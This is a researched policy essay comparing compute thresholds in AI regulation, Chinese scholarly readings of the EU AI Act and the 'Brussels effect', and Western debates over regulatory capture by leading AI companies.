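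Some Chinese legal advice instead treats the rules as a practical problem, which companies may have to deal with whether or not the rules are fair. A report from East China University of Political Science and Law (2026), published on a Shanghai government site for companies expanding abroad, discusses how the rules on general-purpose models will affect how a Chinese company designs its products and enters the European market.

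Silicon Valley investors attack thresholds more directly. In the ABC News report, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objects that lawmakers wrongly assume only a few large companies will ever build the most capable models, and asks what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model above 10^26. His firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in the answer. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the Californian bill, replies in the same report that some objections to the threshold are attempts to avoid any regulation.

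### Who has to comply first

The main problem with the claim that thresholds protect incumbents is that they exempt small developers, at least at first. Supporters consider this exemption one of the main advantages of thresholds. Training compute is expensive, so a high threshold applies to the richest developers but not to universities and small companies. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, defended the 10^26 figure as a clear way to exclude models that could not cause severe harm.

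The early record fits this defence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* names GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, both American, among the models above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 was below it. The European rule therefore burdened OpenAI and Google first and spared DeepSeek, which is poor evidence of a plan to protect the leading developers.

Critics can reply that a fixed threshold catches followers as they grow. Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. If a developer started at DeepSeek-V3's level and increased its training compute fourfold a year, it would pass 10^25 after about 10 months and 10^26 after about two and a half years. By then the leaders would have had years of practice complying with the duties. A threshold could come to favour incumbents in this way, but that isn't evidence that anyone intended it to.

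European governments have made a similar complaint about their own law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. So a bloc's rule can burden its own companies if they are behind in AI. The dispute here is between leaders and followers, and Europeans are among the followers.

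After DeepSeek's rise in January 2025, Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that EU policymakers were considering changes, including a new compute threshold. They could have lowered the threshold to burden a Chinese rival whose model had performed so well with so little compute, but the revised Act of July 2026 keeps it at 10^25. The Commission can still designate individual models, which gives it more freedom to single out a company than a general threshold does. A pattern of designating Chinese models while ignoring equally capable Western ones would be strong evidence of bias.

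Wang Zijian's *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, also offers evidence against the view that the EU AI Act protects incumbents. It found that smaller European companies had more influence over the Act's rules for general-purpose AI than large multinationals did. A single thesis can't settle the question, but it shows that Chinese readers of the Act have another account available to them.

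The simplest way to exempt followers is to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues think regulators should use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it regularly. In the invented example, raising the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in the second year would exempt the follower but still cover the leader. A moving threshold makes it harder for companies to plan, and someone has to decide when to move it. It also stops covering older capabilities, which remain just as dangerous when more developers have them.

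### Thresholds aimed at foreigners

Two other American measures support the Chinese suspicion better than the safety rules do. The 2023 executive order also directed the government to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and it set a preliminary compute threshold for some of the reports the companies would have to file. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 covered foreign transactions to train large models that could help with cyberattacks, and suggested that training compute might be one criterion for deciding which models counted. The rule would not have applied to an American start-up renting the same chips for the same training run.

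In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and widened its controls on chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Chen and Dong object strongly to the rule, which they say extends American jurisdiction to other countries' ordinary trade with China. They expect it to force Chinese companies into second-best technical solutions and raise their research costs.

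The drafters openly meant these measures to monitor or restrict foreigners. The order used a threshold of 10^26 to decide which American developers had to report to their own government, and the export rule used the same number to decide which models foreigners could not freely obtain. It is therefore hard to infer a threshold's purpose from the number alone, so critics of thresholds need to examine what happens to those who cross one.

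### Compute as a poor measure of danger

Critics also object to thresholds on technical grounds unrelated to rivalry between states. They argue that training compute predicts a model's capabilities, and therefore its dangers, less well than lawmakers assumed.

Better algorithms are one reason a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, algorithmic improvements in language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP of training would take only 10^25 FLOP two and a half years later, and a threshold still set at 10^26 would miss models trained with the smaller amount.

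Techniques applied after pre-training widen the gap between training compute and capability. Many improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as an increase of more than twentyfold. With a fivefold gain, a model at DeepSeek-V3's level would perform as if its developer had used 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but the compute actually used would barely change.

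A model can also use more compute when it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better when it had more time to reason, and its small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also found no research showing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause catastrophes, and add that most of the bill's supporters called the figure a rough proxy.

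Specialised models may need very little compute to be dangerous. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-design program, it took under six hours to produce tens of thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons agents. This kind of risk helps explain why the 2023 order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

Some critics of compute thresholds have interests of their own. In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), the AI company Cohere argued against equating compute with risk, and Sara Hooker, who then led its non-profit research arm, wrote that such measures had no clear scientific support. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft, warned that compute could quickly become a poor proxy. Erben and colleagues, whom the European Commission's research service engaged, also found that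 the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. This agreement among people with different interests makes the criticism more credible, though Erben and colleagues still recommend compute as the best measure available before a model's release.

The technical and political criticisms lead to different expectations about China. If compute is simply a poor proxy for danger, a threshold will miss dangerous Chinese and American models alike. It may even help Chinese developers, because American export controls have forced them to do more with fewer advanced chips. A developer that gets the same performance from a tenth of the compute can stay below a threshold that less efficient competitors cross.

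The two criticisms also differ on why an outdated threshold remains in place. Bertuzzi reported in 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had asked for one. Caution or slow administration explains the delay at least as well as rivalry does, because the delay hurts French and German companies as well as foreign ones, and the Commission has to weigh regular updates against companies' need for predictable law. Someone who suspects a power play could still say that the Commission is keeping a rule that will soon catch many foreign models.

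### Capability tests and other alternatives

EU law already treats capability as what matters and uses compute as a quick proxy for it. A regulator could instead test every model directly for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to make a pathogen. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) considers standard safety tests for this purpose. Testing could catch a small but dangerous model and free a large, harmless one from unnecessary duties.

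Capability thresholds nevertheless give more power to whoever defines them than compute thresholds do. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but a capability test requires someone to choose the tasks, set the score that counts as dangerous and decide how hard testers should try to draw out the ability. Dong Ting and other Chinese analysts of risk definitions have reason to watch these judgements. A regulator also can't run the test until a model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

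Chinese institutions have begun to define their own capability thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not let a model cross. The framework has no legal force, but it gives Chinese scientists their own proposal to defend when foreigners present theirs.

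Other alternatives rely on how people use a model or who makes it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists deployment context as a possible element of a legal definition. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines how widely a model spreads among users. A threshold based on the number of users would apply mainly to popular products and exempt most newcomers, but it would miss a dangerous model that only a few criminals use.

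Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, for example once their annual spending on AI research or computing passes a certain amount. This would avoid disputes about how to count each model's compute, and it would let a small company following the leaders grow for longer before the rules applied. It would also cover small models from giants such as Google or Alibaba. The EU's Digital Markets Act takes a similar approach by putting special duties on a few large platforms, and Chen and Dong describe this as a possible way to correct the concentration of the AI market.

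China's filing system for generative AI covers public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, with no exemption for developers below a compute threshold. A small Chinese start-up with a popular chatbot can therefore face duties that a compute threshold would spare it. People who object to Western thresholds on behalf of small developers have the same reason to object to China's system.

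The 2024 ABC News report said that Beijing was also considering measuring compute to decide which AI systems needed safeguards, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* pointed to similar discussions in Chinese policy circles. Several groups of Chinese scholars were drafting a general AI law at the time. Its aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute, according to an editor's note to a discussion by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). The interest in measuring compute suggests that some Chinese officials saw a threshold as a useful tool, whatever its origin, but it does not show that they had decided to adopt one.

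China's merger rules use turnover to decide which deals companies must report, but a developer that gives its model away may have very little turnover. Chen and Dong suggest that regulators reviewing mergers also consider how much data and computing infrastructure a company controls. Compute would then serve as a measure of market power, and the rule would affect incumbents most, including China's own.

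## The EU AI Act and the Brussels effect in Chinese scholarship

An EU threshold binds a developer in Hangzhou only if the developer offers its model in Europe. The threshold would matter far more if companies followed it in every country or if other governments copied it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this wider spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the theory in a 2020 book. Bradford (2021) argued in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, that the EU is the only global regulatory superpower.

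Chinese scholars have reason to study the Brussels effect because the theory explains how one power could get others to adopt its rules without forcing them to, which is close to a definition of discourse power. But they disagree about whether the AI Act will have this effect and what China should learn from it.

### How European rules spread

Bradford's theory has five conditions. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), law scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explain them in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗？*, an article that asks whether the AI Act will produce the effect:

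1. The market is so large that foreign companies would rather comply than leave.
2. The regulator has the skill and legal power to enforce its rules, if necessary by shutting companies out.
3. The regulator prefers strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rule can usually sell elsewhere too.
4. The target of the rule cannot easily move. A company can avoid a tax by moving its headquarters, but it can't take European consumers with it.
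5. Companies cannot cheaply follow the rule in one market and ignore it in the others.

The fifth condition matters most, because the other four explain only why companies obey European law in Europe. Bradford gives three reasons why a company may be unable to split its business. The first is legal, as when the EU blocks a merger between two global companies, which then cannot merge anywhere else. The second is technical. Google, for example, had to change its worldwide operations because it could not store data from Europe separately. The third is economic, when making two versions of a product costs more than making one that meets the strictest rule.

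When a company applies an EU rule worldwide for one of these reasons, Bradford calls it a de facto Brussels effect, which doesn't require any other country to change its law. A de jure effect occurs when another legislature adopts a similar rule, sometimes because companies that already comply want their local competitors to bear the same costs. Su and Shen give the example of a 2003 EU directive on hazardous substances in electrical goods, which influenced laws in China, Japan, South Korea and California.

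The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, carry the heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Companies that offer chatbots or deepfake tools mainly have to disclose that AI is involved, and most other uses carry no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and adds duties for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute.

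### Chinese readings of the Act

Xiong Guangqing and Chen Fei (2025) see the EU's digital laws as a source of power over others. They argue that the EU is building a "digital fortress" that gives it control over the critical points in data, technology and rules, and that it uses access to its market to spread those rules abroad. Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng (2026) of East China Normal University cite their article in *The “Brussels Mirage” under the EU’s Digital Sovereignty Strategy*. "Digital sovereignty" is the EU's own term for its aim of controlling its digital affairs.

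Cai Cuihong and Zhang Ruoyang (2022) of Fudan University examine the EU's talk of "technological sovereignty" and "digital sovereignty" in *“技术主权”和“数字主权”话语下的欧盟数字化转型战略*. They argue that this language helps the EU tighten regulation, build up its technology and publicise its ideas about digital governance. In their view, the EU's digital strategy uses the protection of human rights to pursue aims both inside and outside Europe. They expected the EU to deepen economic cooperation with China while decoupling from it in some digital fields.

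Other scholars discuss European rules explicitly as discourse power. In *欧盟数字贸易规则话语权建构的双轮驱动*, Chen Yongmei and Ji Zhengtan (2025) explain how the EU builds "rule discourse power" in digital trade. The European Commission keeps a "white list" of countries whose privacy protection it considers adequate, and personal data can flow to them more freely. The EU also writes its data rules into trade agreements. Chen and Ji consider this a useful example for China and urge it to build a digital market with international influence.

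Jia Ruizhe and Li Yang (2025) study the Act's effect on Beijing's technology companies in *欧盟《人工智能法案》对北京市科技产业的影响及应对*. They warn of a potential "new small yard" and "new high wall" in frontier technology. The wording echoes "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for tight controls on a few sensitive technologies. The comparison is weak, because American export controls deny technology to Chinese buyers, while the Act lets in any company that meets its conditions. Jia and Li recommend stronger professional associations, better data security and changes to cross-border business.

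Su and Shen, writing before the Act took effect, test the Act against each of Bradford's conditions and find the first four largely met. Few companies can ignore Europe's consumers, and the EU showed it could enforce its rules when it fined Google almost $10 billion between 2017 and 2019. The Act was the strictest AI law anywhere, and it covers the whole chain from developer to user, so companies cannot easily escape it by moving.

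Su and Shen doubt the fifth condition. Digital products are easy to copy and alter, so a developer might make a cheap edition just for the EU, although training a model is so expensive that it might instead build one version to European standards and sell it everywhere. They also think that Europe's distance from the leading laboratories leaves gaps in its legislators' knowledge. For example, general-purpose AI entered the draft law only after ChatGPT became famous.

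These scholars want China to achieve a "Chinese version" of the Brussels effect by using its market size, regulating targets that can't move elsewhere, and writing standards that companies can't follow in only one market. They do not object to the method itself, and anyone who takes their advice has little reason to criticize the EU for using it, though they could still object to a particular rule.

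Wang Xinchen and Liu Yun (2025) object to loose uses of the term "Brussels effect" in an article titled as a clarification of the concept and a correction of misunderstandings. Yu and Shu draw on this article for their definition, under which the EU spreads its standards unilaterally, without international agreements or coercive diplomacy. Read strictly, this definition excludes the trade agreements that Chen and Ji describe. Yu and Shu depart from it themselves when they later count laws that other countries pass under pressure from EU negotiators.

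Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, makes a similar complaint and distinguishes four effects that people often confuse. One is extraterritorial application, where an EU law itself covers companies outside Europe. A Shenzhen company that changes its recruitment software for German customers is only obeying the law where it sells. It would be a de facto Brussels effect only if the company also made the change for customers in Indonesia. Much of the alarm in China about the Act concerns extraterritorial application, which would exist even if no other country followed Europe.

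Some Chinese scholars admire the European approach. *“布鲁塞尔效应”与中国数字治理的制度创新*, an article on the Brussels effect and China's digital governance, urges China to learn from Europe's institutions as it has learned from American technology, and calls this a key variable in China's response to the American technology war. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) suggest in *人工智能立法* that China borrow from the Act for its own AI law, but they want clear safety limits to stop "overstretching security" from harming innovation. Chinese officials usually direct that charge at Washington, but Xu and Zhang are warning China's own legislators. They also hope that fair and inclusive rules would raise China's discourse power.

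### The "Brussels mirage"

Yu and Shu argue in detail that the Act's global influence is largely an illusion. They credit the phrase "Brussels mirage" to Anna-Julia Saiger, who used it in June 2025 on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. By their account, Saiger considered the Act mostly symbolic outside Europe for three reasons: it depends on technical standards, which countries ahead in AI can shape in their own favour; governments increasingly take their own positions on AI; and several, including the United States, Britain, Japan and India, have chosen lighter rules. Japan's law mainly promotes AI, while Singapore and India rely mostly on non-binding guidance.

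Yu and Shu add their own explanation, "technological disempowerment", by which they mean that the EU is regulating a technology that mostly comes from elsewhere. By their figures, American companies released about 73% of the world's leading large models in 2025 and Chinese companies 15%. European companies hold less than 5% of the cloud market, and EU start-ups receive only 6% of global funding for AI start-ups. They trace the consequences for standards, enforcement and the spread of EU rules abroad.

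They argue that the EU has handed much of its rule-making to private standards bodies. The Act states duties in general terms such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and the European standards committee JTC 21 turns them into specifications. The committee has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, but its membership fees keep out many consumer and human rights groups. Its engineers know how to stop a machine from injuring a worker, but they have much less experience deciding how far an employer may invade workers' privacy to prevent injuries, which is a question for legislatures and courts.

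The public also has trouble checking JTC 21's work, because the committee long kept its list of members private and readers have had to pay for its drafts. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled on access to standards, and Yu and Shu conclude from the ruling that such standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must make them freely available. The committee set up a group on inclusiveness in 2025, but Yu and Shu consider this step inadequate and overdue.

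These are good criticisms of the committee's legitimacy, but they don't explain why the Act would fail abroad. The EU has relied for decades on private bodies to write product safety standards, including in fields where its rules spread widely. Delegation may even make the Act easier for others to accept, because the European bodies often adopt standards from ISO and IEC, where China is a full member. Chinese engineers can therefore influence some texts before they reach Brussels.

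Yu and Shu base their argument about enforcement on uneven administration and reluctant companies. Denmark opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new systems, in 2024, while Greece had not announced a plan. Countries such as Italy and Poland chose a single supervisor, while Spain and Finland divided the work among several. Yu and Shu also complain that sandboxes offer small companies only free legal advice. This is too harsh, because the Act protects participants from its fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

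Companies resisted as well. Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In July 2025 European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties. Yu and Shu treat the delays that followed as a concession to this resistance.

Yu and Shu say the main obstacle abroad is the United States. American companies used to follow European rules by default, but since 2025 the US government has removed many of its own AI rules, criticised Europe's and promoted the export of American technology. With the two largest Western economies so far apart, Yu and Shu no longer expect multinationals to choose the European model voluntarily.

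They warn China that a state that regulates without technology ends up with "norms without technology, order without foundation". They advise China not to copy the Act wholesale or rush into a comprehensive AI law, because its existing data laws and separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI can adapt more quickly. They also want technical standards to develop alongside legislation and industry. Su and Shen agree that China's technical strength could help its rules spread, but they want a general AI law with stricter rules for particular uses.

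### What lawmakers finally adopted

Yu and Shu rely heavily on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, but they wrote before lawmakers had finished it. The final version supports the dates they give but not everything they infer from those dates.

| Subject | Yu and Shu's account | Law in force since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, depending on standards | 2 December 2027, fixed date |
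| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, including machinery | 2 August 2028, but no longer applies directly to machinery |
| The Commission's AI Office | Less authority | Larger enforcement role |
| Banned practices | Parliament still inclined to expand the rules | Two new bans from 2 December 2026 |

CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to apply 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or official guidance were available, and no later than the two dates in the table. Parliament wanted more certainty, and in March 2026 its members voted for fixed dates by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, confirms that the agreed text contains fixed dates.

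The final act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. According to the law firm Garrigues in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to start.

The fixed dates weaken Yu and Shu's claim that the core duties will remain suspended until the standards are ready, because the duties will now start on schedule even if standards are missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. If the rest are not ready when the duties start, companies will have to show compliance without the legal presumption that a listed standard provides.

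Other details also weaken the impression that the EU is retreating from the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes, whereas Yu and Shu reported that the Commission was reducing the Office's authority. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes new bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The exemption for machinery does reduce the Act's reach, but SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes that the Commission can add similar safety requirements under the separate law on machinery.

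The European Parliament announced in June that the amendments kept the Act's main provisions, and a legal commentary in the National Law Review warned companies against treating them as a general pause. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" but criticizes them for it, arguing that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Yu and Shu cite earlier work by Raposo on the Act's burden on small companies. The claims that the Act is too weak to influence anyone and too burdensome for companies are hard to reconcile, though each might be true of different parts of it.

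A more basic problem for the mirage thesis is that Yu and Shu reached their verdict in the first half of 2026, before the high-risk duties applied anywhere. Even under the original schedule, nobody could have observed by then whether companies were extending those duties to other countries. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, also had two years between adoption in 2016 and application in 2018. Yu and Shu may be right that postponement makes the EU a less convincing model, but nobody can judge how companies apply the high-risk rules until at least 2028.

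### The five conditions tested

Most of Yu and Shu's evidence of European weakness concerns the supply of AI, but Bradford's first condition is about demand. Britain's departure has reduced the number of EU consumers from the 500 million Yu and Shu mention to some 450 million, but they are still worth selling to. Few of the companies that build the leading models are European, but the same was true of search engines and social networks when the GDPR took effect. Many multinationals still found it more efficient to apply GDPR-style standards across their operations, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

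Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told the 环球时报, the Chinese edition of the *Global Times*, in January 2026 that Europe lacks an independent technical base and has no search engine or operating system. The same article reports that five American companies took 83% of European spending on cloud infrastructure in 2024. Wang regards this dependence as a weakness, and it is one for Europe's economy. But Europe had the same weakness when it produced the best-known Brussels effect in digital policy, so technological strength can't be a general requirement for spreading rules.

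Yu and Shu offer a plausible reason why AI is different. American companies can threaten to leave Europe or delay products there. If Europeans cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere, the size of their market gives them less leverage, because they also depend on the supplier. The threat is weaker when suppliers compete. If Meta withheld a model, a European company could turn to Google, Mistral or a Chinese open model. Yu and Shu's argument would therefore be strongest for a capability that only one or two companies can provide.

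The second and third conditions, capacity and strictness, have weakened somewhat. National supervisors are unevenly prepared, and the EU has postponed the Act's heaviest obligations. Ylönen (2026), in *Reconceptualising the Brussels Effect*, describes the effect as "entering uncharted territory" because corporate lobbying and foreign influence now test the EU's capacity and the strictness of its rules. However, the Commission itself is already enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

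Yu and Shu misapply the fourth condition, the "inelastic regulatory target", when they argue that Europe's turn towards deregulation undermines it. The condition concerns whether the regulated activity can escape the rules, not whether the regulator still wants to be strict. A developer that moves its laboratory from Paris to California is still subject to the Act if it sells to Europeans. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, compares Bradford's theory with a view in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other. On that view, a foreign government that rejects parts of the Act is contributing to a common experiment, and the EU has not necessarily lost a contest.

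The fifth condition remains the weakest, as Su and Shen thought. In *欧盟数字市场治理规则“布鲁塞尔效应”的限度与我国因应*, a study of European digital-market law, Zhao Haile (2023) had already found that digital companies limit the reach of EU rules in practice. They separate their European business, create distinct legal entities, choose which law and courts govern a contract, and write special privacy policies for Europeans. An AI company could do much the same with a recruitment tool by providing logs, warnings and human review only in its European version.

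How easily a company can limit its compliance with a rule to one market depends partly on the stage of a model's life at which the rule applies. A company can tell users in France that they are talking to a chatbot and omit the notice in Thailand. But if a developer removes a copyrighted book from its training data to meet its obligations in Europe, the book is missing from the model everywhere, unless the developer pays to train a second model. Safety evaluations fall in between, because a developer can use one set of results in every market but may still publish them only where the law requires it.

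The duties that companies would find hardest to split by market therefore fall mainly on general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. That makes Yu and Shu's case weakest for the models that matter most in disputes about frontier safety. Meta's refusal to sign the code does little to change this, because the code is voluntary and the Act's duties apply to Meta regardless. Better evidence for a mirage would be a pattern of companies training separate European models or withholding their best models from Europe for years.

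### Few copies, and little reward for copying

The evidence on legislation supports the mirage thesis better. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that few countries had imitated the Act. Peru had two AI laws that resemble it, though analysts doubted that the country could enforce them, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. South Korea's AI law has since taken effect, with special duties for "high-impact" systems, but it is lighter than the EU's.

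Similar laws would not prove European influence. Su and Shen find that most major governments already share principles on AI, such as reliability, transparency and respect for rights, and that the Act covers nearly all of these principles. A country that legislates on them may have drawn on the Bletchley declaration or on its own experience. To show a de jure Brussels effect, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a copied definition, the same list of high-risk uses or a legislator who cites the Act.

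Chen and Ji's account of the "white list" suggests why the GDPR spread more widely than the AI Act. A country that brought its privacy law close to Europe's could hope for easier transfers of personal data, which its companies wanted. The AI Act has no comparable list, so copying it wins a country no special access to the European market. Zhao argues that governments and companies weigh costs against benefits before they accept EU rules. For the AI Act, the benefit is much smaller. This explanation would apply even if Europe led the world in AI.

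Doubts about the Act's global reach also predate the Chinese debate over the mirage. Before the Act became law, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* forecast only a limited Brussels effect. Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the Act will become a global standard. Yu and Shu also cite Almada and Radu's *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), but it supports their case less than they imply. Almada and Radu thought the Act would probably produce a Brussels effect, but worried that a side effect would undermine the EU's attempt to spread its values along with the Act's text.

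### Does the power move to Washington?

Yu and Shu remain concerned about foreign rule-setting even if Europe can't make others follow its rules. They argue that AI has turned the United States from a follower of rules into a leader, and they point to an American plan to export a complete "technology stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners.

*涉外法治视野下欧美补贴规则外溢的检视与中国镜鉴* (Huang Ke'er, 2025) compares how European and American subsidy rules spread abroad. The EU tends to rely on its market and its values, while the United States works through small groups of countries and uses its political and economic strength. If this comparison also holds for AI, a country could reject every American law and still end up with American standards because it bought American chips and cloud services. The country would have chosen to buy them, but switching later could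 be expensive.

This dependence is a reasonable worry, but it differs from the original fear. A country that depends on American suppliers may have few safety rules imposed on it, since Washington now objects to many of them. Its problem would be that a great power's ecosystem is hard to leave, as Yao and colleagues described. Countries that depend on Chinese suppliers would have the same problem, so Washington would not be the only one to gain power.

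Europe hasn't simply accepted American leadership either. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, find that the Trump administration's hostility to European technology rules has so far accelerated the EU's efforts to depend less on both Silicon Valley and China. Those efforts might eventually provide some of the industry that Yu and Shu say European rules lack, but a competitive cloud company would take years to build.

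Some of the influence Europe hoped for may also have passed to no other power. Yu and Shu themselves describe "selective adoption", in which most countries take individual tools from EU law and leave the rest. These governments are exercising their own judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one great power or another must always set the rules. Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders* argues that a regulation has to be good before others will treat it as a model, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. If that is right, the EU could regain influence by writing better rules that foreign governments adopt on their merits.

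The Act also tests the claim that whoever defines a risk first shapes what later counts as compliance. The EU passed the first comprehensive AI law, yet Japan, Singapore and India chose different approaches. Going first gave Europe less control over other countries' definitions than many Chinese accounts of rule-setting power would predict. The claim still holds inside the European market. From December 2027, a Beijing company that sells recruitment software in Germany will have to follow the EU's definition of high risk, even if no country outside Europe adopts it.

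## Regulatory capture in Western and Chinese criticism

Western critics of AI regulation also ask who gains from a rule, but they usually mean companies rather than countries. They use the term regulatory capture for regulation that comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Since 2023, investors, open-source developers and some scientists have accused leading American AI companies of asking for safety rules that would shut out competitors. Chinese writers now quote these critics, and some accuse the American state of the same thing.

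### Why a company might ask for regulation

The usual source for the idea of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971. Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but economists have identified the article with the idea ever since.

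Stigler asked why an industry would want rules when it could ask for money. American quotas on imported oil cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He answered that a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while a rule that keeps newcomers out lets existing firms keep the whole gain. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

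Such a rule can look like a safety measure. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the public had good reason to worry about damage to roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. A 14,000-pound load did the same damage to the road in either case, but a truck running between two stations competed with the railway.

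Stigler also counted the protective tariff as a way of controlling entry, so his theory already covered governments that exclude foreign producers to please their own. The Chinese extension is therefore a smaller change to the theory than it may seem. In Stigler's account, though, consumers at home pay for the tariff, so the industry gains but the country as a whole does not.

Later economists have softened the theory. A retrospective in ProMarket says that Stigler "overclaims", and Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by Sam Peltzman. In this version, a rule can protect the public and still favour large firms. For example, the United States requires drug makers to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can afford that proof far more easily than small ones.

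Bruce Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" model, which he sets out in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, explains how such rules win support. Baptists want to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same ban because it gives them a day without legal competition. A rule lasts longer when both groups support it, since one supplies a respectable reason and the other has money at stake.

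### The 2023 licensing dispute

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for a new agency that would license powerful AI systems and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon supported licensing and compared it to a driving test.

The day after the hearing, the economist Joshua Gans objected that licensing was "about as classic a restriction on entry as you can get". He said licences could help OpenAI in two ways. Investors might avoid start-ups that had to pass tests the leading companies had helped to design. A start-up that succeeded anyway might sell itself to a licensed company, much as small biotechnology firms sell themselves to drug companies. Gans preferred a system in which developers register their models and pay for any harm they cause.

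Open-source models strengthened the suspicion. An internal Google memo leaked that same month argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors, and that free models were catching up with both. Gans replied that a licence requirement would be a good way to create one. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* also took up the dispute that month.

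These critics gave a sound account of what licences might do, but had much less evidence about motives. Yandle admits that nobody can know whether Altman's appeal was altruistic. OpenAI was also lobbying the EU to keep its models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. This is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI wanted heavy regulation everywhere, but it is what one would expect if the company wanted only the rules that suited it.

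Some critics accept that many people who warn about AI are sincere. The computer scientist Andrew Ng says he respects the honesty of people who truly fear human extinction, the Baptists in Yandle's model, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to the bootleggers, the companies that use talk of danger against open-source competitors.

At the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. The investor Kyle Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, matched each large company's position to its business. In his account, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had invested in closed models, favoured control, while Meta, which wanted better models for its own products, favoured openness.

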